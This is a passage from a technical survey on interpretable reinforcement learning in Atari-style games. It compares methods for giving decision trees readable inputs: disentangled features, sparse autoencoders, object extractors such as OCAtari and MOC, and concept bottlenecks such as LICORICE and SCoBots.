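This task tests whether people can compare numbers with thresholds. Participants would do equally well if the features had random names, because they never need to know what F13 is. In Lipton's terms, the task measures whether the tree is simulatable, not whether its inputs can be interpreted. To test understanding, researchers could show participants a frame, move one ghost closer and ask whether the action changes, which nobody could answer from the displayed tree alone.

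The published questions don't fit the displayed tree either, although Qian and colleagues say they based them on it. Each question gives values for Features 2, 4 and 12, which in the first question are 6,909.615, 2,007.798 and 15,111.683. The tree's root tests F13, which is not one of these features, so a participant could not take the first step. If the questions' features are numbered from zero, Feature 12 would be F13, but its values would be more than 500 times as large as those in the worked examples, and F7, which the next test needs, would still be missing. The questions probably belong to a different tree, perhaps one built on an earlier extractor, so the participants' answers are not good evidence about the published tree.

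### RAMi: disentangled features

Disentangling means training the extractor to make each number capture one independent factor, such as the position of one object, instead of a mixture such as a or b. *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combined disentangling with trees in a method called RAMi. Liu also led the earlier work on pixel trees for Flappy Bird.

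RAMi's extractor divides the frame among three masks, which in Flappy Bird cover the background, the pillars and the bird. It then compresses each masked region into 16 numbers, which a decoder uses to redraw the region. Training favours accurate redrawing and penalises numbers that depend on one another. This replaces 49,152 pixel values with 48 features.

Requiring features to be independent does not determine which ones the extractor learns. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that without labels or built-in assumptions, many different sets of features fit the same images equally well. RAMi's built-in assumptions are the division into objects and a prior that depends on the action and the reward. To check whether they help, Liu and colleagues trained each type of extractor twice from scratch, paired up the features of the two copies and measured how well the pairs correlated. Both assumptions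 raised the correlation, while ordinary variational autoencoders (the same kind of compressor without these additions) showed no sign of learning the same features twice. This test is useful because a feature whose meaning changes with every training run can't be given a lasting name. However, a feature that mixes several properties would also pass if the same mixture reappeared in every run.

RAMi's tree predicts the teacher's advantage for an action, which is how much more return the teacher expects from that action than from the state in general. RAMi chooses splits with a Monte Carlo tree search rather than greedily. The search tries out sequences of splits and scores the resulting trees for accuracy and size. The table gives the number of leaves, with the fit in parentheses. Fit is the reduction in variance from the splits, times 100, so higher is better.

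| Features | Tree learner | Flappy Bird | Space Invaders | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pixels | CART | 1,007 (8.51) | 705 (4.96) | 642 (4.79) |
| pixels | VIPER | 453 (8.57) | 525 (4.63) | 653 (5.28) |
| disentangled | CART | 204 (8.23) | 375 (5.21) | 315 (5.67) |
| disentangled | VIPER | 191 (8.50) | 313 (5.26) | 319 (6.05) |
| ordinary autoencoder | RAMi's search | 61 (7.83) | 85 (4.82) | 85 (6.58) |
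| disentangled | RAMi's search | 62 (8.53) | 76 (5.37) | 83 (7.53) |

Replacing pixels with disentangled features cut CART's trees to between a fifth and about half of their size. The better search then cut them to less than a third of that. This search was too slow to run on pixels, so it needs a small number of features, but they don't have to be disentangled. With the ordinary autoencoder, whose features differ from run to run, the trees' fit was 8% to 13% worse but they were about as small, so a tree's small size is not evidence that its features mean anything.

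These numbers measure how closely the trees match the teacher's estimates, not how well they play. In the earlier Flappy Bird comparison, a closer match did not always go with better play.

To find out what a feature represents, Liu and colleagues used latent traversal. They moved one feature from its lowest to its highest value, held the others fixed, and looked at how the redrawn picture changed. They concluded that Z3,1, the first feature of the third object, is the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar. One rule in the tree gives an advantage of 0.23 if the action is "down", Z3,1 is at least 0.12 and Z3,4 is at least 0.71. A reader can roughly interpret the threshold on Z3,1 but not the one on Z3,4, because the two traversals in the paper don't include Z3,4.

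Liu and colleagues showed such traversals to 12 people who work with reinforcement learning and asked them to choose from five descriptions. All 12 chose the distance between bird and pillar, the answer Liu and colleagues count as correct. Only 7 recognised what a saliency map (a picture of the pixels that influence the network) captured, and 4 recognised what the pixels in a pixel tree captured. But 7 also chose "the location of the bird" for the traversals. This is understandable, since moving the bird past a stationary pillar changes both its location and its distance from the pillar. Location and distance are different inputs for a tree, because only the distance stays useful when the next pillar has a different height. Liu and colleagues write that there is "no guarantee" that such features have a clear meaning in every game.

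### Naming features after training

Researchers can name a feature before training, as in a concept bottleneck, or afterwards, as with RAMi's traversals. Naming features afterwards does not restrict what the extractor learns, but a learned feature may have no suitable name.

If the true state is available, a program can suggest descriptions of the learned features. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) fitted a separate decision tree to each neuron of a robot's policy to predict the neuron's response from the true state. Each path through such a tree is a candidate description, for example "the angle is below this value and the speed above that one". They also measured how much more information the best-matching neuron carries about each description than the second-best does. In simple control tasks,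 a larger gap was associated with shorter explanations (rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.51). Two other measures of disentanglement showed almost no such relationship, so a good score on one of them doesn't imply that the neurons are easy to describe.

Sparse autoencoders are the more common tool for large networks. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that they are needed because of superposition, in which a network represents more quantities than its internal activity has coordinates. Each coordinate of a robot policy's activity therefore takes part in representing several quantities, and none has a meaning that a person can name. A sparse autoencoder translates the activity into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment, and learns to rebuild the original activity from that list. People or language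 models then name the features. *From Input to Output* (2026), which concerns language models, distinguishes naming a feature by the inputs that activate it from naming it by its effect on the output. In a game, the inputs would be frames and the effect would be the actions that the feature promotes.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent drops shapes into four buckets and has to work out which of two rules applies from which moves are accepted or rejected. Tan and colleagues called a feature selective for a concept if the concept was present in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature was active. At least one selective feature was active in every relevant decision for the chosen bucket, and in 78.5% of them for the chosen shape. However, a tree would need a cleaner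 input, because the agent had chosen a given bucket in only 51.3% of the decisions where any of that bucket's selective features was active. Each feature adds its own false positives to the combined set.

This case also differs from a pixel-based game because the agent receives shapes and positions as symbols. Tan and colleagues did not alter any features to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. Their list of features is also long. The network's activity has 256 coordinates, but one of the features they describe is number 8,720. The feature "the agent chooses bucket 2" again describes the decision, so a tree that tested it would explain very little.

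*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that explanations should be understandable to people, testable in controlled experiments and precise enough to allow interventions. A feature's name can be tested in this way. Suppose someone looks at the frames where a Pong feature is high and names it "ball height". A good player keeps the paddle close to the ball, so a feature that really tracks the paddle would still match the ball's height in recorded games, and more recordings would not expose the mistake. Editing a frame would expose it, because if the name is right, moving only the ball changes the feature by the expected amount and moving only the paddle does not change it.

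It also matters whether the agent uses the feature. In the game Freeway, Norton found agents with active neurons that could be removed without affecting the return, because an agent can get about 65% of the best score by always moving up, without using the screen. To test whether the teacher used Z3,1, Liu and colleagues set it to zero, redrew the frame and passed it to the teacher, and the predicted advantage fell from 0.23 to 0.11. That is decent evidence that the teacher uses the feature, provided the decoder drew a realistic frame, but the test would give the same result if Z3,1 were the height of the bird.

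A tree reduces the work of naming learned features, because only the ones it tests need names, and a tree of depth three tests at most seven. But checking even one name properly requires the true positions of the objects in many frames. Anyone who can reliably get those positions from the screen could give them to the tree instead of the learned features.

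## Extracting objects and their coordinates from game frames

An object extractor turns a frame from the screen into an object-centric state, which is a list of objects with properties such as class, position and size. A tree can't use this list directly, because each test in a tree always refers to the same input, but the list's length and order can change from frame to frame. The list first has to be converted into a fixed-length vector in which, for example, the second number is always the height of the ball.

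### From a frame to a vector

The conversion takes five steps:

1. Find the objects, usually by drawing a box around each one.
2. Classify them, for example as ball, own paddle and opponent's paddle.
3. Track them by matching each box with a box in the previous frame. The change in position gives the object's velocity.
4. Assign each object to a slot, which is a fixed group of places in the vector.
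5. Fill the slots of objects that are missing from the frame.

Suppose the ball in Pong was at x = 96 and height 118 in the previous frame, and is now at x = 100 and height 120. Its velocity is 4 pixels per frame to the right and 2 upwards. With the two paddles, the vector for this frame has 15 numbers:

| Slot | x | y | vx | vy | present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 100 | 120 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
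| own paddle | 142 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| opponent's paddle | 18 | 112 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The hand-written Pong tree needs only three of these numbers: the ball's vx and the heights of the ball and the agent's own paddle.

Between points, the screen shows no ball. If the extractor fills the ball's slot with zeros, the ball seems to be in the bottom left corner. When a new ball appears at x = 80, its calculated velocity is 80 pixels per frame to the right, and the tree may move the paddle even though the ball is flying towards the opponent. A program can avoid this by calculating velocities only for objects present in both frames. The last column, which records whether a ball is present, also helps because the tree can check it before using the ball's position.

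Slots cause more problems when a game has several objects of one class. If two aliens in Space Invaders swap slots, both seem to jump across the screen, and a test on "alien 3" now applies to a different alien. Good tracking prevents the swap. Another option is to sort the aliens by distance from the player, so that the first slot always holds the nearest one. That slot is easy to understand, but its velocity is wrong whenever another alien becomes the nearest.

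In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much slot order can matter. Their agents had to find the one object that differed from all the others, using slots that a network called SLATE filled in no fixed order. Agents succeeded in 98% of episodes when they processed the slots with a transformer, which can compare them regardless of order, but in only 24% when they used an ordinary network that reads each slot at a fixed place. A decision tree also reads fixed places, but the drop might be smaller for a tree given coordinates, because the slots in this experiment held learned vectors.

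### OCAtari: positions from the console's memory

The most convenient source of object positions in Atari games is the console's memory. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) introduced versions of the games that list each object's class, position, size and colour. Only small things that the player can interact with count as objects. To find where the console stores each property in its 128 bytes of memory, they let people and programs play, tracked the objects on the screen, and correlated every property with every byte. They also changed individual bytes and watched how the picture changed. Some games encode positions indirectly (in Kangaroo, the player's vertical position is stored as a category), so OCAtari needs separate decoding rules for each game.

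OCAtari can also find objects in the picture by colour. In Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, so the colour filter uses the fact that the paddle stays between the white lines. Reading the memory instead is about 50 times faster on average.

Researchers usually rate extractors by their F1 score. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, recall is the share of real objects that the extractor reports, and

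F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An extractor that finds both Pong paddles, misses the ball and reports two objects that don't exist has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.57. Another measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area that the reported and true boxes share by the area they cover together. Small position errors greatly reduce IoU for small objects. If a ball is 2 pixels wide and 4 high, a box that is one pixel too far to the left has an IoU of 0.33.

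With a random player, memory reading had an F1 of 94.3% in Pong and an average of 91.3% across games. These scores measure agreement with OCAtari's own colour filter, so some disagreements aren't errors. For example, the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, and memory reading reports them even in frames that don't show them. An object counted as found if the two methods' estimates of its centre were within five pixels of each other. This tolerance is larger than the four-pixel threshold in the Pong tree, so even a perfect F1 doesn't guarantee that the tree picks the right action when the ball and paddle are almost level.

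Delfosse and colleagues also trained neural networks on the coordinates of the moving objects in the last two frames. On eight games, these networks did at least as well as networks trained on pixels, so OCAtari is a good tool for developing a tree and for checking other extractors. But because OCAtari is not a vision system, a tree that depends on it can't play when only the picture is available.

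### Detectors that need labels

The simplest detectors compare the picture with stored examples. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used hand-made templates of each object in five Atari games and tested them on 100 labelled frames per game. Precision was 1 in every game, so the templates never reported a false object. F1 ranged from 0.93 to 0.98, and the lowest score implies a recall of 0.87, which means the templates missed about one object in eight in that game. Templates work this well because Atari games draw an object from the same few pixel patterns.

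When objects vary more in appearance, researchers can train a detector on pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Boosted by External Knowledge* (2017) used the YOLO detector because it was fast enough to run during play. Its mean average precision, which averages precision over different levels of recall and over all classes, was only 53.47 out of 100. About two thirds of its errors were detections of objects that weren't there. Later detectors are better, but someone still has to label frames for each new game. These labels let the detector name the objects it finds, which a readable tree requires.

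### SPACE and MOC: objects without labels

*SPACE* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to find objects without labels. The network divides the frame into a grid, and each cell can describe at most one nearby object with four variables: whether an object is present, its position and size, its depth (which determines which of two overlapping objects is in front), and its appearance. The network redraws each object from its description and places it at the stated position, while a separate part of the network draws the background. Training rewards accurate redrawing and penalises descriptions that differ too much from prior assumptions about, for instance, object size.

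Lin and colleagues explain that SPACE may split a large object into several boxes if the assumed object size is too small, and may miss small objects if it is too large. They sometimes discourage splitting by adding a penalty for objects that touch the border of their box. In *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022) built symbolic policies on SPACE and found that the policy could cope with a split object by always using the same piece. A decision tree could do the same if the object always splits the same way.

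Redrawing also gives the network little reason to find a small ball. A ball of 2 by 4 pixels covers 8 of the 33,600 pixels in a frame, so leaving it out hardly changes the result. MOC, short for motion and object continuity, adds two losses that address this. Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity*. For the first loss, a standard technique called optical flow finds the pixels that moved between frames, and training pushes SPACE to place its boxes there. The second loss compares the appearance codes of objects in consecutive frames:

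loss = sum of λ · similarity(a, b) over all pairs

Here a is an object in one frame and b an object in the next. If b is both the closest to a in position and the most similar in appearance, the two are probably the same object and λ is negative. Otherwise λ is 1. Lowering this loss makes an object's codes more alike over time and different objects' codes less alike.

The OCAtari paper compares F1 scores, in per cent, on seven games:

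| Game | SPACE | SPACE with MOC | OCAtari's memory reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.7 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.4 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Space Invaders | 87.5 | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Tennis | 3.6 | 40.2 | 99.3 |
| Average of all seven | 31.5 | 77.3 | 93.9 |

In MOC's own evaluation on eight games, the average was 38% without MOC and 85% with it. Most of the improvement came in games where SPACE had almost completely failed. MOC favours moving objects because it looks for motion. The MOC paper acknowledges this as a limitation, since a stationary key or ladder can matter as much as a moving enemy.

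Neither method labels the objects it finds, so Delfosse and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the appearance codes and a few labelled examples. With one example per class, it was right 65% of the time on average with MOC, 3.5 times as often as with SPACE alone. They then tested networks that had learned to play from perfect positions on the extracted positions, with the classifier trained on 16 labelled examples per class. In Pong, the average return was 20 with perfect positions, −11 with MOC and −21 with SPACE alone. The best agent with MOC reached 4.8. A detection score near 90% therefore doesn't ensure competent play, at least for a policy that has never encountered extraction errors. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) later built a complete agent on SPACE with MOC in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*.

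### General-purpose vision models

Segmentation models divide a picture into objects and mark the pixels of each with a mask. Developers train these models on large collections of natural images, but the models often work on games that were not in the training data. A program can use the centre of each mask as the object's coordinates.

In OC-STORM, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) used two such models, Cutie and SAM2, which also track objects from frame to frame. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* requires the user to specify the number of objects (three for Pong) and mark the important ones in 6 to 12 frames. This is much less work than labelling a training set, and it fixes the slots in advance. However, the models consistently detected all the objects that matter in only 13 of 26 Atari games, including Pong but not Breakout,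 Freeway or Ms. Pac-Man. OC-STORM also doesn't give its agent coordinates. Cutie describes each object with 2,048 unnamed numbers, so a tree would have the naming problem again unless it used the masks.

Vision-language models, which accept pictures and answer in text, can find and name the objects. In *See, Symbolize, Act*, Baghel and Chopra (2026) asked three of them for object coordinates in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, using 100 frames per game that deliberately included hard cases. The average F1 was 0.715 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.189 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.124 for GPT-4o. Claude scored lowest on Pong, at 0.58, although Pong has the fewest objects. Its Pong score was only 0.28 at the original size of 160 by 210 pixels, so enlarging the frames doubled the score without adding information. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Speed is another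 obstacle, and Baghel and Chopra paused the game at every frame while the model decided.

### INSIGHT: coordinates refined by reward

Large vision models are slow, but a small network can learn to imitate them. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in INSIGHT, which they present in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary neural network to play the game, and record 10,000 consecutive frames towards the end of its training.
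2. Segment the first frame with a model called FastSAM, and follow the objects through the recording with a tracker called DeAOT. Run FastSAM again every tenth frame to pick up new objects.
3. Run the tracker over the whole recording once more to get a table of positions and sizes for every frame. Objects that are absent get the coordinates (0, 0) and a mark saying that they don't exist.
4. Train a small network to predict from the frames which objects exist, where they are and how big they are. The position error counts only for objects that exist.
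5. Train this network further while the agent learns to play, so that reward can improve it too.

INSIGHT's final policy is a set of equations in the object coordinates. The policy is trained to imitate a neural network that plays the game using the inner layers of the same extractor that supplies the coordinates. During play, INSIGHT masks the coordinates of missing objects so the equations can't rely on values that don't correspond to any object in the frame.

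The equations, like a tree, need a vector of fixed length. INSIGHT allows for up to 256 objects in every game, which makes 2,048 inputs with two coordinates per object over four frames. Pong's three objects account for only 24 of them. Someone also has to work out which object is which before the equations make sense. A tree could replace the equations, but its hard tests don't pass on a gradient, so imitation errors couldn't be used to adjust the coordinates as they can with equations. It would be simplest to refine the extractor first and fit the tree afterwards.

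Luo and colleagues tested whether reward improves the coordinates by comparing INSIGHT with a version whose extractor stayed fixed after the fourth step. The errors in the table are the average distances between the extracted and recorded positions of the objects that the equations use, as percentages of the frame's width or height. The last two columns compare the equations' return with that of a neural network trained from reward on the same frames.

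| Game | Error, fixed | Error, refined | Return, equations | Return, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.1 | 1.3 | 20.9 | 20.4 |
| Seaquest | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2,665.7 | 1,804.8 |
| Space Invaders | 11.1 | 8.1 | 1,232.6 | 1,184.6 |
| Freeway | 18.7 | 14.8 | 32.7 | 28.7 |
| Breakout | 2.5 | 5.4 | 409.6 | 259.6 |

Refinement reduced the error in most games but doubled it in Breakout, though the comparison is somewhat uncertain because the two versions may use different objects. In Pong, an error of 1.3% is under three pixels vertically, which is good enough for most decisions. In Freeway, 14.8% would be about 31 pixels, yet the equations played better than the network. A policy can evidently earn a high return from coordinates that are far from the objects they are meant to describe. If a tree used those coordinates to test whether a car was above row 90, its reader would be misled about the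 car's position.

### What a list of objects leaves out

Even a perfect list of objects usually leaves out walls, mazes and platforms, because they count as background. This is harmless in Pong, where the walls never move and a tree can learn their positions as thresholds. The maze in Ms. Pac-Man is harder to learn. The console's memory doesn't store it as objects, so OCAtari doesn't supply it, and a tree would need separate tests for many places to learn where the player can turn.

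The number of objects is a second difficulty. Pong has three moving objects, but Space Invaders can have 20 to 50 objects on the screen. The designer has to either drop some objects or reserve enough slots for the busiest frame, and most of those slots are often empty. Delfosse and colleagues chose Boxing and Pong for their playing experiments with MOC because these were the only games in their set with a fixed number of objects.

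The list may also contain unnecessary information. OCAtari has a setting that removes scores and remaining lives, because the agent rarely needs them. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, point out that extra information adds noise and makes shortcuts more likely, while too little information prevents the agent from learning a good policy. Designers have to balance the two before training, when they choose the classes, the maximum number of objects and the properties of each. For example, a list of positions omits the colour of the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, which shows whether they are dangerous.

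INSIGHT's experiments give a rough estimate of how much return is lost by using object coordinates instead of frames. Luo and colleagues trained one network on the predicted coordinates alone and another on the frames. The network trained on coordinates had a lower return in six of nine games, including 1,614 against 3,868 in BeamRider, but a higher return in Enduro, Breakout and Freeway. Errors in the predicted coordinates caused some of the difference, so the results overstate the loss that would occur with error-free coordinates.

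### OCCAM: keeping the picture but only the objects

Blüml and colleagues responded to these problems with OCCAM, which blacks out everything in the frame except the objects and feeds the result to a neural network. The designer doesn't have to choose slots, and in the simplest versions doesn't have to choose classes or properties either. OCCAM has four versions. Object masks keep each object's original appearance, binary masks replace each object with a white box, and class masks shade the box according to the object's class. Planes use a separate black-and-white picture for each class.

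In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent with ordinary frames scored 3,174, while agents with OCCAM scored between 4,549 and 7,188, even though their input didn't show the maze. They had probably learned the layout from experience. Removing the background was a drawback in Riverraid. All agents scored about 8,000 in the normal game, but when the researchers straightened the river, the agents with OCCAM dropped below 3,000, while the agent that could see the banks still scored 6,689. The masks came from OCAtari, so the results don't include the detection errors of a real extractor.

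Blüml and colleagues also tested agents in a version of Pong where the opponent stops moving while the ball flies towards the agent. An agent given a list of object properties saw its score drop from 21 to −21 because it had relied on the opponent's paddle, whereas one given object masks still scored 20. They attribute this to the convolutional network, which processes neighbouring pixels together and so tends to use the ball next to the paddle. In a list, the opponent's paddle is as easy to use as the ball. A decision tree given the same list could learn the same shortcut, though its designer can leave the opponent out.

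OCCAM's solution doesn't work for a decision tree because its output is still an image. Four stacked masks contain as many values as four ordinary frames, and using three planes per frame would triple that number. A test on a plane is readable, since it checks whether the ball covers a certain pixel. But the lower bound on pixel tests still applies, so a tree would need hundreds of tests to locate a small ball. Replacing each box with the coordinates of its centre would solve this, but would again produce a list of objects.

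### When object-centric pretraining helps

An extractor takes time to build and train, so it is useful to know when one is worth the effort. Yoon and colleagues compared extractors pretrained without labels against several networks that represent the frame as a whole or divide it into fixed regions. They used simple images that the extractors could separate into objects correctly, so that poor detection wouldn't distort the results.

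When the agent only had to reach a known target and avoid other objects, most methods succeeded more than 80% of the time, and extracting objects gave no clear advantage. When the agent had to push the target to a certain place, only SLATE and an ordinary convolutional network came close to the roughly 80% success rate of agents given the true state. Extracting objects made a big difference when the agent had to compare objects to find the odd one out. Agents using nearly any of the pretrained extractors did about as well as those given the true state, while networks that divided the picture into fixed regions failed. The benefit of extracting objects thus depends on whether the decision involves relations between them.

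The agents also coped well with more objects than they had been trained on, but new colours were harder. In the comparison tasks, the success rate with the true state fell from almost 100% to 30% or less, because that state describes each type of object by a number and the agent had not learned what the new numbers represented. The success rate mostly fell less with pretrained extractors. A tree that tests class numbers would have the same weakness with new classes.

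On Atari, object descriptions helped OC-STORM much more in the 13 games where its segmentation model found all the important objects. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent these descriptions in addition to the picture and trained it on only 100,000 frames. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, adding the descriptions raised the average score from 148% to 186% in those games, but only from 81% to 83% in the other 13. The agent could still use the picture when the model missed an object, which a tree with only the object list can't do.

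## Concept bottlenecks: features defined by people or by language models

A list of object positions doesn't contain everything a tree might need. In a game with locked doors, it also matters whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. A designer can list such quantities in advance, train a network to predict them from the frame, and give the policy only these predictions. This is called a concept bottleneck, and it consists of two maps:

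ĉ = g(x), a = f(ĉ)

The concept predictor g turns a frame x into a short list of named values ĉ, and f turns those values into an output, which for a policy is the action a. Since f never receives the frame, every action depends only on the named values. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to Koh and colleagues' 2020 work on image classification, where a program might recognise a bird species from concepts such as wing colour. A decision tree can serve as f, and an object extractor with fixed slots can serve as g, with object positions as the concepts.

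### Three ways to train the two maps

Independent training fits the predictor g on labelled frames and f on the correct concept values, and the designer connects them afterwards. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions, including the wrong ones. Joint training fits both together by minimising a weighted sum of the output loss and the concept loss.

The choice affects how a reader should interpret the tree. Suppose g always reports the ball three pixels too low. With independent training, the tree learns to move up when the ball is more than four pixels above the paddle, but because of g's error, the paddle only moves once the real ball is more than seven pixels above it. With sequential training, the tree compensates by learning a threshold of one pixel. It then plays correctly, but a reader who takes the name "ball height" literally gets the rule wrong by three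 pixels. With joint training, g's output may also drift further from the true height if that improves f's output.

The Pong agents learned from perfect positions but then had to play with positions extracted by MOC. This was in effect independent training, and their return dropped sharply. INSIGHT starts with sequential training and later trains its extractor and policy together.

A concept bottleneck also allows interventions, in which someone overwrites a concept value and reruns f. Suppose the paddle in Pong is at height 100 and the ball is approaching at height 120, but g outputs 90 for the ball. The hand-written Pong tree moves the paddle down. If it moves the paddle up after someone replaces 90 with 120, the mistake was in g, not the tree. Interventions work best when f has learned from correct values. If someone corrected the ball's height for the sequentially trained tree, it would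 move the paddle up too early, because its one-pixel threshold compensates for an error that the correction has removed.

An Atari agent that repeats each action for four frames makes 15 decisions per second, so nobody can correct its concepts during play. Such interventions are more useful for analysis. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) overwrote concepts in teams of agents and measured how much their performance dropped. This distinguished teams that coordinated from teams whose agents acted independently. The coordinating agents relied heavily on which way their teammates were facing.

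### What concept labels cost

A concept-based policy usually learns jointly, with the loss

L = L_RL + λ · L_concept

L_RL is the loss of the reinforcement learning algorithm, L_concept measures the errors in the predicted concepts, and λ sets their relative weight. Suppose slightly distorting the predicted ball height would lower L_RL by 0.01 and raise L_concept by 0.02. With λ = 1, the total loss would rise by 0.01, so training would discourage the distortion. With λ = 0.1, the total would fall by 0.008, so training would encourage the distortion, and the "ball height" feature would no longer measure exactly the ball's height.

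The concept loss requires a correct label for every state the agent visits during training. In a simulator, a program can read the labels from the game's code or memory. Elsewhere, a person or another model has to supply them. Ye and colleagues report that joint training used 10 million labels for Pong, which would take a person about seven years of full-time work at five seconds per label.

Their method, LICORICE, needed 5,000 labels for Pong, or about seven hours of work. It divides the labels over several rounds, each with four steps:

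1. Let the current policy play, and keep each state with a fixed probability so that the collection doesn't fill up with nearly identical frames.
2. Train several concept predictors on the existing labels, and find the states on which they disagree most. If three of five predict "door open" and two predict "door closed", the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.
3. Have an annotator label those states.
4. Continue training g on all the labels, then freeze it and train f from reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

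Spreading the labels over several rounds helps because a better policy reaches new states, and g needs labels for those states too. When Ye and colleagues used all 500 labels in a single round on CartPole, the return dropped to 53% of the maximum.

The table compares the number of labels. The last column shows LICORICE's return when the vision-language model GPT-4o supplied the labels, as a percentage of the return PPO reached with the true concepts.

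| Game | Concepts | Labels, joint training | Labels, LICORICE | Return with GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole from pixels | 4 | 4 million | 500 | under 25% |
| DoorKey | 12 | 4 million | 300 | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 1 million | 300 | 88% |
| Boxing | 8 | 15 million | 3,000 | under 25% |
| Pong | 7 | 10 million | 5,000 | under 25% |

With correct labels, LICORICE reached nearly 100% in all five games. Those labels came from the games' code or memory and stood in for a person who makes almost no mistakes, so the results don't show how well LICORICE works when people make ordinary labeling errors. GPT-4o did well in the two grid worlds, where most concepts have few possible values. In Boxing, 82% of its labels were wrong, even though Ye and colleagues accepted positions within five pixels of the true one.

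A high return did not require accurate concepts. In Pong, Ye and colleagues kept adding labels after the return had reached 99% of the maximum, to bring the concept error below 25%. Many of these errors may be small, since each concept has hundreds of possible values and only the exact one counted as correct. Still, a designer who tracked only the return would have stopped labelling before the concept values were accurate enough for a reader to rely on.

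Concept predictors can also learn from more realistic images. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, trained one on robot data to recognise concepts such as whether a bowl is present or an object has been grasped. Its mean accuracy was 91.9%. This accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often each concept applies, because a predictor that always answered "absent" would usually be right about a rare object.

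### Which concepts to include

Long lists of concepts take more labelling and are harder to read, but short ones may omit something the policy needs. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automated the choice of concepts in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. Their concepts are yes-or-no statements such as "the ball's horizontal velocity is below −1". These are the same as the axis-aligned tests in a tree, so choosing concepts means choosing which tests a tree may use.

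A concept is relevant if the policy would confuse states that call for different actions without it. To measure this, Raman and colleagues define the distance between two states as

D(s, s′) = max over actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

where Q(s, a) is again the expected return after taking action a in state s. Suppose the ball in Pong is ten pixels above the paddle. If it is approaching, moving up is worth 0.9 and staying put 0.2. If it is flying away, both are worth 0.7. The distance between these two states is 0.5. A concept list without the ball's direction gives them identical descriptions, which is the same problem that created label noise when a tree lacked the direction.

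The abstraction error ε is the largest distance between any two states that share a description. Raman and colleagues show that the best policy on the chosen concepts satisfies

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

where V* is the value of the best policy overall, V_c that of the best policy on the concepts, and γ the discount factor. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the right side is 20,000 · ε, so an error of only 0.01 permits a loss of 200, although returns in Pong range only from −21 to 21. The bound is a reason to look for concepts with a small ε, but it doesn't predict how well the policy will play.

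Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), uses integer programming to choose at most k concepts from a list. It minimises the total distance between the pairs of states that the chosen concepts fail to separate, and the concepts must separate at least 75% of the pairs that call for different actions. DRS takes its states from recorded games. It needs estimates of Q, so someone has to train an ordinary agent first.

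Raman and colleagues used DRS to choose a quarter of the concepts in each of five tasks (57 of 228 in Pong). With perfect concept values, DRS had the highest return in every task except Pong, where it did poorly. Its lead over the next-best method in the other four ranged from 5% in Boxing to 159% in CartPole. When a network predicted the concepts from images, DRS or a variant that allows for prediction errors was best or nearly best in all four tasks tested.

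A policy needs accurate predictions of its concepts as well as good concepts. On a scale from 0 to 100, CartPole agents reached 77 with three concepts and 95% accurate predictions, but scored at most 38 with two concepts and at most 43 with 85% accuracy. In Pong, even 95% accuracy was not enough. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, all 57 concepts would be right in only about 5% of frames.

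DRS can only select concepts from the list it is given. On a data set of bird pictures, it selected the same 112 of 312 concepts that earlier researchers had chosen by hand. But ranking the concepts by how much they vary gave the same selection, so the match is weak evidence for DRS in particular.

### SCoBots: from frames to a tree

The policies in LICORICE and DRS are neural networks, so only their inputs are readable. Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, end in a decision tree. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built them in four stages:

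1. An object extractor turns the last few frames into a list of objects with properties such as class, current and previous position, size, orientation and colour.
2. Fixed functions turn the objects into relations, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network with two layers of 64 neurons learns from reward, using PPO, to choose actions from these values.
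4. VIPER distils the network into a decision tree.

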